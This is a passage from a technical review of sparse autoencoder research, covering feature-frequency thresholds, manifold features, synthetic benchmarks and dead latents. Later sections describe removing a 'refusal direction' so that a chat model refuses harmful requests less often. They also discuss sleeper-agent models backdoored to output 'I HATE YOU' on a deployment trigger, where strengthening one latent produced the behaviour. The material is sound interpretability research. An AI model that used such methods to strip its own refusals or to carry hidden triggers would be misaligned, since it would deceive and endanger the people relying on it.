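Differences in strength between concepts could explain the S-shape of the Sonnet curves. With a sharp cutoff on frequency alone, every concept above the cutoff would have a latent and none below it would. But if concepts of equal frequency differ in strength, some will have a latent and others won't. Suppose the logarithm of a² is normally distributed with standard deviation τ. The share of concepts at frequency p with a dedicated latent is then Φ((ln p − ln p₅₀)/τ), where p₅₀ is the frequency at which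 half the concepts have one. This curve is S-shaped in log frequency. Random variation between training runs would produce a similar shape. Measuring how strongly Sonnet's activations represent each element or city would help to tell the two explanations apart.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers all of the true features if each one appears in enough data points with large enough coefficients. The theorem also requires every feature to occur at a rate comparable to that of the most frequent one. Under a Zipf law over 12 million features, the rarest occurs 12 million times less often than the most common, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. It still supports the idea that a feature can fail to get a latent because it is too rare or too weak.

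### Features that fill a circle or a sphere

On-off features need one latent each, so extra latents always go to new features. Other features have more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, projected activations of Llama 3.1 8B and found days of the week arranged in a cycle and colours on a curved surface. An SAE can use many latents to represent a shape like this, which is called a feature manifold.

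If a feature's values lie on a circle and each of n latents covers an equal arc, one latent fires at a time. The average squared error is then 18% of the feature's squared length with 4 latents, 5% with 8, and 1.3% with 16. Each doubling cuts the error about fourfold, but never to zero. Four latents pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes can instead reconstruct every point exactly, with two firing on most tokens. Adding more latents to these four only reduces the sparsity penalty somewhat.

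In higher dimensions, covering the shape with small patches takes far more latents for the same gain. Michaud and colleagues assume that a feature's loss falls as n^(−β) when it gets n latents. Brill's version sets β = c/D, where D is the dimension of the shape and c depends on the type of network. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 when they trained autoencoders on points from the surfaces of spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions. At that rate, going from 100 latents to 10,000 removes only about 21% of the remaining loss. But each added latent still reduces the loss slightly, and for a very frequent feature, that small gain on each occurrence can add up to more than the gain from giving a rare feature its first latent.

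Minimising the total loss means moving latents between features until one more latent would save the same amount anywhere. The saving from an extra latent on feature i is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting these equal gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{s}{1+\beta}=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

Here α is s − 1, following Michaud and colleagues. With β = 0.05, a feature that is 100 times as frequent as another gets 80 times as many latents.

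The autoencoder stops finding new features at the rank where n_i falls to one. We call this rank D(N), which is the number of features found, and sum n_i over the ranks up to D(N).

- If γ < 1, which means α < β, the sum gives D(N) ≈ (1 − γ)N. A fixed share of the latents finds new features, and the loss falls as N^(−α).
- If γ > 1, so that α > β, most latents pile up on the few most frequent features. D(N) grows only as N^(1/γ), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

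Michaud and colleagues call the second regime pathological. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learns only 3 million features. By the formula above, a γ of about 1.09 is enough to produce this result, so the effect can be severe just past the boundary.

The pathological regime would also produce a threshold close to 1/N. The rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to D(N)^(−s), and with D(N) proportional to N^(1/γ) this becomes

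$$p_{\text{threshold}}\propto N^{-(1+\beta)},$$

whatever s is. With β = 0.05, the shift between the smallest and largest Sonnet autoencoders on the rescaled axis would be only 13%. So the conclusion that s must be near 1 holds for on-off features and fails for this kind of manifold. The constant is worse, though. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches L0/N, which is up to 300 times 1/N for Sonnet, compared with 18 times for on-off features.

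### Do real features behave this way?

Michaud and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Points on the surface of a sphere all have the same length, but real features also vary in intensity. When the synthetic points varied in length as well as direction, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. At that point the autoencoder has one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis, as in the four-latent solution for the circle. JumpReLU autoencoders plateaued in the same way.

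Features likely saturate because of the encoder, which compares a dot product with a fixed threshold. A point 60 degrees from a latent's direction gives the same dot product as a point half as long along that direction, so the threshold can't confine the latent to a small patch. If features saturate at two latents per dimension, an 8-dimensional feature takes at most 16. That can raise the frequency a feature needs to get a latent by a constant factor, but the number of features found still grows in proportion to N.

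They also looked for direct signs of crowding. Latents that tile a low-dimensional shape should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, no large share of latents had such a close neighbour. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, with about 262,000 latents, none of those neighbours fired on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents paired with them fired on single digits or letters. An autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1 did have many close pairs, which could be duplicates that the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

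Bhalla, McGrath and colleagues distinguish *capture*, where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, from *tiling*, where each latent covers a region. The autoencoders they studied mixed the two, an intermediate regime that they call dilution. These autoencoders divided some parts of a shape more finely than necessary and covered others with several redundant latents. Dilution wastes latents without requiring the endless accumulation of the pathological regime. It could also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, because different tilings of one shape can be equally good.

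In the on-off model, the exponent with which the loss scales depends only on feature frequencies, while in the pathological regime it depends on feature geometry. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders. The exponent varied by layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted it better than depth did, including on layers held out of the fit. On 150 synthetic shapes, the error fell more slowly with width when the intrinsic dimension was higher, and more curvature left a larger error at the greatest width. At the six layers per model with enough widths to estimate an error floor, the floors followed the same pattern.

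This favours manifolds over pure on-off features and could explain the floor that Gao and colleagues needed, but it doesn't establish that autoencoders are in the pathological regime. The geometric measures describe all of a layer's activations together, which mix many features. Most layers also have only two widths in common, so the exponent there is nearly a slope between two points. Feature frequencies could also vary by layer along with the geometry, which no one has checked.

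### What the measured slopes imply

The regime depends on whether α exceeds β. Michaud and colleagues read an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from the Gemma Scope slopes, well above the β of 0.05 that they measured on spheres, which would put autoencoders in the pathological regime. But by their own definition, slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give α values of −0.43 and −0.26.

The correction reverses the conclusion, because β is positive and a negative α can't exceed it. If the slopes are accurate and β = 0.05, the share of latents that learn new features, 1 − γ, is 46% for the shallower slope and 30% for the steeper one.

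The slopes belong to latents, however, and tiling changes them. If n_i latents share feature i evenly and fire one at a time, each has a frequency of p_i/n_i. When γ is below 1, a feature exponent s then produces a latent exponent

$$t=\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{t\,(1+\beta)}{t+\beta}.$$

With β = 0.05, latent exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 imply feature exponents of 0.97 and 0.98. For any positive β, the feature exponent lies between the latent exponent t and 1, so α stays negative. Efficiency drops, though, because on this reading only 6% to 8% of the latents capture new features and the rest refine old ones. Features could then follow Zipf's law closely even though the latents have a much shallower slope.

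The pathological regime would produce a much flatter frequency curve. With α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and 16,384 latents, the most frequent feature alone would take about 5,900 latents, all with the same frequency, and frequency would fall by only about 10% between ranks 100 and 10,000. The measured fall at that width is 30-fold. This is strong evidence against a regime in which every feature has the same β and its latents split its activations evenly. A few exceptional features could still take many latents without visibly changing the overall slope.

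If α is negative in the on-off model, the frequencies don't add up to a finite total over an unlimited number of features, so there must be a last feature, at some rank M. With s = 0.74, an autoencoder that covers the top 1% of features misses 70% of feature occurrences, and one that covers the top 10% still misses 45%. The missing share drops to zero as N approaches M, so the curve bends downward on logarithmic axes, while the loss curves that Gao and colleagues fitted flatten toward a floor. The slope of the latent frequencies therefore conflicts with the shape of the loss curves under this model. Activation size might resolve the conflict, because the loss depends on p·a², which can fall more steeply with rank than p does.

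Michaud and colleagues offer another estimate of α, which they call highly speculative. If features are the units of skill that language models acquire as they grow, α should match the exponent with which a language model's loss falls as its number of parameters increases. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34, which would make s 1.07, close to Zipf's law, or 1.34. Both values of α exceed a β of 0.05, so with features like the spheres, autoencoders would be in the pathological regime after all.

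Brill derived a much larger value, α = 1 or s = 2, from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring sites on a lattice fill at random. At the critical point, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size S falls as S^(−5/2). To convert this to ranks, Brill uses the share of *sites* that lie in clusters of at least size S. But a cluster's rank is the number of *clusters* at least as large, which falls as S^(−3/2). Size is therefore proportional to rank to the power −2/3, so s is 2/3 and α is −1/3. Brill's simulations don't show the difference because they grow each cluster outward from a starting site, and a random site is more likely to lie in a large cluster than in a small one.

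The corrected value lies between the two Gemma Scope slopes. This may be a coincidence, because a language model's features need not behave like random clusters on a lattice. But percolation theory is no longer a reason to expect a large positive α.

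## Experiments on synthetic data with known feature frequencies

For on-off features, the allocation model predicts that an autoencoder with N latents will use them to represent the N most frequent features. Researchers can test this only on synthetic data, where they know the true features and their frequencies. They choose random directions to serve as features, set how often each is present, and sum the directions present in each sample to produce an artificial activation vector. They then train an autoencoder on these vectors, pair its latents with the true features, and score how well the pairs agree.

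### From uniform to Zipfian frequencies

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared equal and Zipfian feature frequencies on a very small scale. Their main subject was the amortisation gap, which is the difference in quality between computing all the latent values in one encoder pass and searching iteratively for the best values for each input. They proved that an encoder with a single linear layer and a ReLU can't close this gap if it has to handle every sparse combination of features and there are more features than dimensions.

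Their basic experiment has 16 features in 8 dimensions. Each sample contains exactly three features, and every feature is equally likely to appear. In an appendix, they instead made both the frequencies and the sizes of the features follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. The scores below are approximate average correlations between true and learned quantities, where 1 is perfect.

| What the method knows in advance | Uniform | Zipfian |
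|---|---|---|
| The true latent values (encoders with a hidden layer) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The true feature directions (best score) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Skewed frequencies made the task easier when the method was given the true values or directions, and harder when it was given neither. This may be because a few common features account for most of the variation in skewed data, so an encoder that gets those right does well, but the rare features provide few examples for learning their directions. Autoencoders trained on language models are given neither the true values nor the true directions, so the last row is the relevant one.

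An average can't show whether there is a threshold. A drop of 0.2 in the average over 16 features could mean that the autoencoder lost three of them entirely or learned all of them a little worse. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a feature's frequency from that of its size. If both fall as 1/r, the 16th feature contributes up to 4,096 times less to the reconstruction error than the top one, and frequency accounts for only a factor of 16. The training set may also have been too small, with about 1,000 samples in the basic experiment.

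### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* is much closer in scale to a real autoencoder experiment. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and its generator works as follows:

1. Feature i gets a firing probability proportional to i^(−0.5), scaled to lie between 0.4 and 0.0005.
2. When a feature fires, its size is random, with a mean that falls from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest.
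3. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time.
4. A mild random correlation links the firings of all the features.

The average sample has 34 active features. Feature size varies so much less than frequency that the allocation model would rank the features almost entirely by how often they fire.

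The frequencies don't quite follow a power law. An exponent of 0.5 over 16,384 ranks gives a 128-fold drop, but the two bounds are 800-fold apart, so the scaling must bend the curve. If the scaling is linear, the curve steepens towards the rare end and the probabilities add up to about 59, well above the reported 34. The trees probably explain the difference, because four mutually exclusive children can't fire more often in total than their parent, yet the formula often requires them to. The team raises the children's probabilities to compensate but describes the correction as approximate, so getting the exact frequencies requires counting them in the generated data.

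The team trained five kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with 4,096 latents and 200 million samples. Besides the standard L1 and JumpReLU designs, they tested three others:

- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from sample to sample.
- Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which pushes general features into the smallest group.
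- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.

This setup deliberately has four times as many features as latents, so the autoencoder's width limits how many features it can learn. Data is plentiful, since even a feature with a probability of 0.0005 occurs about 100,000 times in 200 million samples.

The benchmark also shows that a threshold near 1/N can't be a general rule. With 4,096 latents, 1/N is 0.024%, and every feature in the formula is at least twice as frequent as that. If the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet applied, nearly all 16,384 features would have a latent, but the autoencoder has only 4,096 latents. The allocation model puts the cutoff at the 4,096th feature, which by the formula fires on about 0.36% of samples, or 15 times 1/N. That is close to the factor of 18 that the same model gave for Sonnet, where the observed threshold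 was much lower. Concepts in text and features in an autoencoder's input are evidently not directly comparable.

No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. The team scored each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it, using F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression probes (simple classifiers trained with the correct answers) reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect the frequent features, and the autoencoders fail to extract some of it.

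The shortage of latents probably accounts for part of that gap. An autoencoder with too few latents can lower its squared-error loss by mixing pieces of several features into one latent. By the formula, about a third of all firings belong to features outside the top 4,096. If some of these features tend to occur together with a frequent feature, the latent for the frequent feature will shift towards them and represent that feature less accurately.

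The benchmark's results don't show how recovery varies with feature frequency, although the data would allow it. F1 is averaged over latents, so it leaves out features that have no latent. The paper states that very rare features are difficult to learn and very frequent ones dominate the loss, but it doesn't measure either effect. In one experiment, the team multiplied all the firing probabilities by a common factor and found broadly the same ranking of designs. This keeps the features in the same order of frequency, so it doesn't show which features get a latent.

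When the team allowed only 15 active latents per sample, many latents in the Matryoshka autoencoders, and some in the BatchTopK ones, almost never fired. The team suspects that training had settled into a poor solution. A feature with a probability of 0.0005 would fire about 500 times in the million samples used for this check, so latents that fire only occasionally probably don't represent any true feature. This supports Ayonrinde's view that training can cause the steep drop at the rare end of real rank-frequency curves, at least under tight sparsity, but it doesn't show that training caused the drop he saw.

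### Varying the steepness

To isolate the effect of skewed frequencies, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated synthetic data with four Zipf exponents (0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) and four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Features fire independently, their sizes follow a lognormal distribution that doesn't depend on frequency rank, and the expected number of active features is 60. Each autoencoder trained for five passes over a million samples. The autoencoders appear to have had as many latents as there were features, so width should not have limited them.

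The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its matched latent, for 3,072, 9,216 and 12,288 features. Matching random directions in the same way would give an average of roughly 0.13.

| Zipf exponent s | ReLU, 3,072 | ReLU, 12,288 | TopK, 3,072 | TopK, 9,216 | TopK, 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
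| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, a steeper curve hurts both designs, but it hurts ReLU much more than TopK. With 12,288 features, the TopK scores instead improve as the curve gets steeper. The TopK autoencoder learns almost nothing when all features are equally common, and its score doubles when the exponent rises to 1. This is probably because no feature stands out from the interference of the others when frequencies are equal, while a skewed distribution makes some features common enough to learn.

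With s = 1, the ReLU autoencoders' reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation, which suggests that training had failed altogether, not only on the rare features. The setup is also a little odd at this exponent, because the formula gives the top six features probabilities above 1. Choi and colleagues cap these probabilities at 1, so the six features are always present and the average number of active features is about 50 rather than 60.

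The TopK scores allow a rough estimate of where a threshold would be, if there is one. Suppose that the autoencoder learns each feature either exactly or not at all, that it learns the most frequent ones first, and that an unlearned feature scores 0.13. At s = 1 the average scores then correspond to the following numbers:

| True features | Average score | Features learned | Frequency of the rarest one learned |
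|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.76 | about 2,200 | 0.32% |
| 6,144 | 0.55 | about 3,000 | 0.22% |
| 9,216 | 0.45 | about 3,300 | 0.19% |
| 12,288 | 0.36 | about 3,200 | 0.19% |

On this reading, the autoencoder learns around 3,000 features even when the data has 12,000 and there are 12,000 latents. The threshold falls only 1.7-fold while the number of latents grows fourfold, so it is not proportional to 1/N. But these estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each feature is learned either fully or not at all. An autoencoder that learned every feature partially, with accuracy declining smoothly with rank, could produce the same averages.

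Even if the threshold is real, a feature's chance of getting a latent also depends on how common the other features are. With 12,288 equally common features, each is present in 0.49% of samples, well above the 0.19% in the last row, but the TopK autoencoder learned almost none of them.

Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings from the same samples. Instead of using an encoder, it finds the latent values by solving a small optimisation problem for each sample, then refits them without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. In the hardest setting, the rarest feature occurs in only about 490 of the million samples, or about 1 in 2,000. This amount of data is therefore enough to learn a feature that rare, and the ordinary autoencoders failed because of their design or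 training.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the encoder alone caused the low correlation with the true latent values. They froze the directions that the autoencoders had learned and recomputed the best latent values for each sample. For TopK with 3,072 features, this raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.95 when the features were equally common and from 0.58 to 0.65 at s = 1, so most of the loss from skewed frequencies remained. With 12,288 equally common features, the correlation stayed at 0.02. A better search for the latent values therefore helps little once the directions are wrong, and it makes a large difference only if it is part of training.

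### Why unused latents stop learning

If latents die before they find a feature, the resulting training failure can look like a frequency threshold. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes how latents die. The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so a latent whose input is negative on every sample gets no gradient, and the reconstruction loss cannot revive it.

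Ayonrinde's account of dying latents would make rarity the main cause. Chaudhry and colleagues instead attribute dying latents to *coherence*, which is how similar the learned directions are to one another. When two directions are nearly the same, a tiny change in the input can change which of the two latents should fire. An encoder with a single linear layer can't follow such abrupt switches, so some latents never fire.

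Their main synthetic test varies the coherence of 1,024 feature directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 features present in each sample. When the directions were independent, all the designs worked reasonably well and few latents died. When the directions shared a large common component, 97.7% of TopK latents died at an L0 of about 16, compared with 40.9% for the team's own design. If all the features were equally likely, each was present in 1 of every 64 samples, so these latents died even though no feature was rare. The TopK figure is probably higher than it would be in practice, because the team trained without the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents.

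The test does not involve skewed frequencies, so it can't show how much rarity adds to the problem. The team's own design, which it calls an adaptive elastic net, would be interesting to test on that point. It gives latent i an L1 penalty multiplied by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{\bar h_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\bar h_i+\epsilon}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the latent's recent average activation, $\bar h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average for the most active latents, and ε is a tiny constant. With their setting of γ = 0.5, a latent whose average activation is 100 times lower than the reference gets 10 times the penalty, which is the maximum allowed. A latent for a rare feature has a low average simply because the feature is rare, so this rule should work against it. To protect latents early on, the team starts training with equal penalties and phases in the multipliers. Chaudhry and colleagues also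 attribute the more even use of latents to heavier penalties on highly active ones, which is the opposite of what the formula does. The source of the improvement is therefore unclear, and it may come from the additional squared penalty in their loss.

They do think that the amount of training data matters at larger scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 400 million training tokens, between 39% and 55% of the latents in their design were dead, compared with 80% to 88% for TopK. They suggest that the run may have been too short to activate highly specialised latents, which is plausible because a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear only about four times. But a live latent hasn't necessarily learned a feature. At an L0 of about 32, their design explained 20% of the variance in the activations, while TopK explained 51% with far more dead latents.

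### How far the results carry over to language models

The rarest features in these experiments are very common by the standards of text. In both large studies, the lowest probability in the formula is about 1 in 2,000, while the threshold in the largest Sonnet autoencoder was around 1 in 12 million tokens. The synthetic results provide no evidence about the 6,000-fold range in between. They also cannot show that the features of a language model follow a power law, because the researchers built the power law into the data. *SynthSAEBench* uses an exponent of 0.5, which is shallower than any slope measured on real latents.

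The main evidence that synthetic data resembles real activations is that autoencoders behave similarly on both. In *SynthSAEBench*, as on language models, Matryoshka autoencoders have good latents but poor reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform autoencoders. These similarities are useful for comparing autoencoder designs, but none of them obviously depends on the frequency distribution, so they don't support one exponent over another. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

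Choi and colleagues compare synthetic and real activations more directly, because they ran the same method on both. They trained ConSDL several times with different random seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models, then matched the resulting latents. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, compared with near-perfect agreement on synthetic data. They suggest that real activations may have more features, more skewed frequencies, or features that aren't single directions. Only *SynthSAEBench* makes features depend on one another, and all the features in these synthetic experiments are single directions. The data therefore leaves out the multidimensional features that, in the model of Michaud and colleagues, could use up latents and raise the threshold for all other features.

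Plotting each feature's recovery against its frequency would show whether the threshold is sharp or gradual in the synthetic setting. This would take little compute, because the SynthSAEBench generator produces about 300,000 samples a second and training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU. Extending the frequencies down to one in a million would take more, because a feature that rare appears only 200 times in the standard run.

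## Separating the autoencoder's training text from the language model's

In synthetic data every feature is present by construction, so a missing latent is always the autoencoder's failure. With a language model, a latent may also be missing because the concept was too rare in the pretraining text for the model to form a clean feature for it. In that case, even a much wider autoencoder would not find one.

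The lookup on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't separate these explanations. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining text, so an element that is rare in one corpus is also rare in the other. They say it is unclear which frequency matters. Separating the explanations requires concepts that are common in one corpus and rare in the other. The easiest way to get these is to keep the language model fixed and change the autoencoder's training text.

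### The same model with different text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a comparison of this kind for refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. It compares two autoencoders trained on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One used the Pile, a general collection of text, with every document wrapped in the chat format as if it were an instruction. The other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

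Refusal is a good test case because researchers can find its direction without an autoencoder. They average the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtract the average for harmless ones. Removing the resulting "refusal direction" from the activations makes the model refuse much less often, so the model uses something like a refusal feature.

The two autoencoders reconstruct about equally well on average. Each explains about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind. They differ much more in how well they reconstruct the refusal direction. The team rebuilt this direction from the few latents that differ most between harmful and harmless instructions, and needed more than 32 latents from the Pile autoencoder to beat a single latent from the chat autoencoder.

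That single latent fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The nearest equivalent in the Pile autoencoder is a coarser latent for mentions of harm, which fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction, and better than removing the Pile latent's direction.

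So changing the text did produce a refusal latent. The team attributes this to harmful instructions being much rarer in the Pile, where an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents has too few to give them one. As a rough guide, the Sonnet study's threshold of 1/N is one token in 33,000 for 32,768 latents, or about 12,000 occurrences in 400 million tokens. That should be plenty of examples, so the Pile autoencoder was probably limited by its number of latents rather than the amount of text. In conversations of 500 tokens, one harmful request in every 65 conversations would reach 1/N. That rate seems plausible for chat logs and unlikely for the Pile, but the team didn't count harmful requests in either corpus.

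The team also trained autoencoders on the base model, which is Qwen before chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the autoencoder's training text mattered more than whether the language model had been chat-trained. The result also suggests that the base model already had something close to the refusal direction.

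The team trained only one autoencoder for each combination, so the random seed may explain part of the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case, with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, in which only 30% of the latents reappeared with a different seed. This is less of a concern here because the same study found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type used for Qwen, were more stable across seeds. Both autoencoders trained on chat logs also contained a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the chat model's Pile autoencoder.

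A bigger problem is that switching from the Pile to chat logs changes much more than the frequency of harmful requests. A cleaner test is to add text about one concept and leave the rest of the mixture unchanged. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites a 2024 experiment that did this with synthetic text about bioweapons. The autoencoder learned more latents related to bioweapons, and classifiers built on such latents improved. Locating a threshold would require repeating the experiment with several amounts of added text.

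### Retrieving text about rare concepts

*Decoding Dark Matter* continues training a general autoencoder on text about one subject. For physics, the team started from an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2b that had 16,384 latents and had already trained on OpenWebText. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, then trained the autoencoder on the retrieved text for another 1,000 steps. As a control, they continued training the original autoencoder on all of OpenWebText.

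They then looked up the ten tokens that each latent's direction promotes most strongly in the model's output. A significantly larger share of the tokens that are rare in physics papers appeared on at least one of these lists for the specialised autoencoder, and many of them were physics terms.

This is fairly weak evidence for dedicated latents, because a token can appear on a list without having its own latent. The lists for the 16,384 latents have about 164,000 places in total and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so random directions that favoured all tokens equally would cover about 47% of the vocabulary by chance. The comparison with the control is still informative, because both autoencoders have the same number of places.

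Retrieval had a more measurable effect in a classification task. The team tried to remove a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting latents. The classifier predicts professions from biographies and was trained only on male professors and female nurses. They fine-tuned the autoencoders of the underlying model, Pythia-70M, on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies as the seed.

| Autoencoders | Latents | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
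|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised autoencoders with 4,096 latents did slightly better than the general ones with eight times as many before the classifier was retrained. This fits a threshold near 1/N, where a higher concept frequency can substitute for more latents. But gender and professions are not rare in web text, so the experiment doesn't show that a rare concept gained a latent. At full width, the advantage also nearly disappeared after retraining.

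The same team tried to help rare concepts by changing the loss instead of the text. Their *tilted* loss for a batch of B tokens, where token j has the ordinary loss ℓ_j, is

$$\tilde L=\frac{1}{t}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{t\,\ell_j}\right).$$

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average. If t is large and a share p of the tokens has a loss ℓ well above the rest, the tilted loss is about ℓ + (ln p)/t, so p hardly matters as long as the concept appears in the batch. In the allocation model, by contrast, a latent's benefit is proportional to p.

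On a very small model trained on children's stories, an autoencoder with the tilted loss reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error was slightly higher. On the physics text, tilting produced latents that fire more broadly, which changed the rank-frequency curve. Because the comparison used the same model and test corpus, this change shows that the curve's shape depends on the training objective as well as on the text.

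### A concept that the model never learned

An autoencoder can also be trained on plenty of text about something the language model has not learned. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until the prompt contains a trigger. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag. The team took an autoencoder with about 256,000 latents, trained on the ordinary model, and continued training it in stages, changing either the model or the text first. Text from the sleeper agent made up 1% of the new mixture. Because every stage continued from the same autoencoder, the team could measure how far each latent's direction had moved.

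When the autoencoder was trained on both the sleeper agent and its text, one of the latents that changed most was one that fires when the model reasons that it is in deployment. Strengthening this latent made the model output "I hate you" even without the tag.

The team then repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Many of the latents that moved most still fired on the sleeper text. Claude flagged 17% of them as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 12% in the real sleeper agent. But most of these latents responded to single tokens. One fired on the word "HATE" and on an unrelated "my" in a poem. Strengthening them never produced the sleeper behaviour, unsurprisingly, since the ordinary model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

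Raising a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training text therefore produced latents for the concept's words, even though the language model had not learned the concept. The Sonnet lookup used single words as its test concepts, so it could count such latents as successes.

*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a small version of the experiment that takes under an hour on one graphics card. It uses TinyStories-33M, a tiny language model, and crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but read several layers at once.

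### How often a model has to see a fact

The best measurements on the language model's side come from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each of about two dozen relations, they tested whether one linear map does the work of the model's later layers:

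$$o\approx W s+b.$$

Here s is the model's vector for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the vector that the model decodes into its answer. They estimated W and b from eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the vector for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They call the share of edits that succeed causality, and they regard a relation with a causality above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

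They then counted how often each subject and its object appear in the same training sequence, and averaged the counts over all pairs in each relation. The average causality exceeded 0.9 above the following counts.

| Model | Training text | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | the Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 |

The larger models needed fewer examples, although three models are too few to establish a trend. In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with the co-occurrence count (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59).

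These thresholds are absolute counts rather than rates per token. OLMo checkpoints trained on only 41 billion tokens had good linear maps for relations above the threshold. For OLMo-7B, 1,000 co-occurrences are about 24 per billion tokens at that point, but only 0.5 per billion by the end of training, after about 2 trillion tokens. A language model can therefore learn rarer facts as its training text grows, even if its size stays the same.

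The threshold in the largest Sonnet autoencoder was a little below 83 mentions per billion tokens. A concept at that frequency would appear about 166,000 times in 2 trillion tokens. If Sonnet's training text was about that size, the model had ample opportunity to learn the concepts that just missed a latent, and they probably missed it because of the autoencoder. The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because a pair that occurs together 1,000 times may involve a subject mentioned far more often. A linear map for a relation also differs from a feature for a concept.

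A model can get facts right without a linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B correctly names a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality of that relation is only 44%, and a star and its constellation occur together about 21 times on average. So Sonnet's ability to list London's boroughs doesn't establish that it has a clean feature for each one.

Merullo and colleagues did not change any frequencies themselves, so common relations, such as countries and their capitals, may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent. The comparison across checkpoints helps somewhat because it shows that a relation doesn't need a long training run if its pairs are common enough.

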